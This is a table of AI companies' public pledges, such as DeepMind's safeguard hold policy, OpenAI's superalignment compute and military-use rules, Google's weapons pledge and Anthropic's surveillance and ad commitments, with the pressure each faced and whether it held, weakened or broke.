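| Google DeepMind: put a model on hold if safeguards aren't ready, or add other protocols (2024) | Competition, February 2025 | Weakened |
| OpenAI: 20 percent of its 2023 computing power for superalignment | Other teams' demand for chips, 2023–24 | Broken, according to former staff |
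| Google: no AI for weapons (2018) | Military demand and competition, February 2025 | Broken, after apparently holding in 2018 |
| OpenAI: no military uses | Interest in military work, January 2024 | Weakened |
| Anthropic: no mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons | Pentagon ultimatum, February 2026 | Held |
| OpenAI: don't optimize ChatGPT for time spent (2025) | Advertising, since February 2026 | Untested as far as outsiders can see |
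| Anthropic: no ads in Claude (2026) | No serious need for ad revenue yet | Untested |
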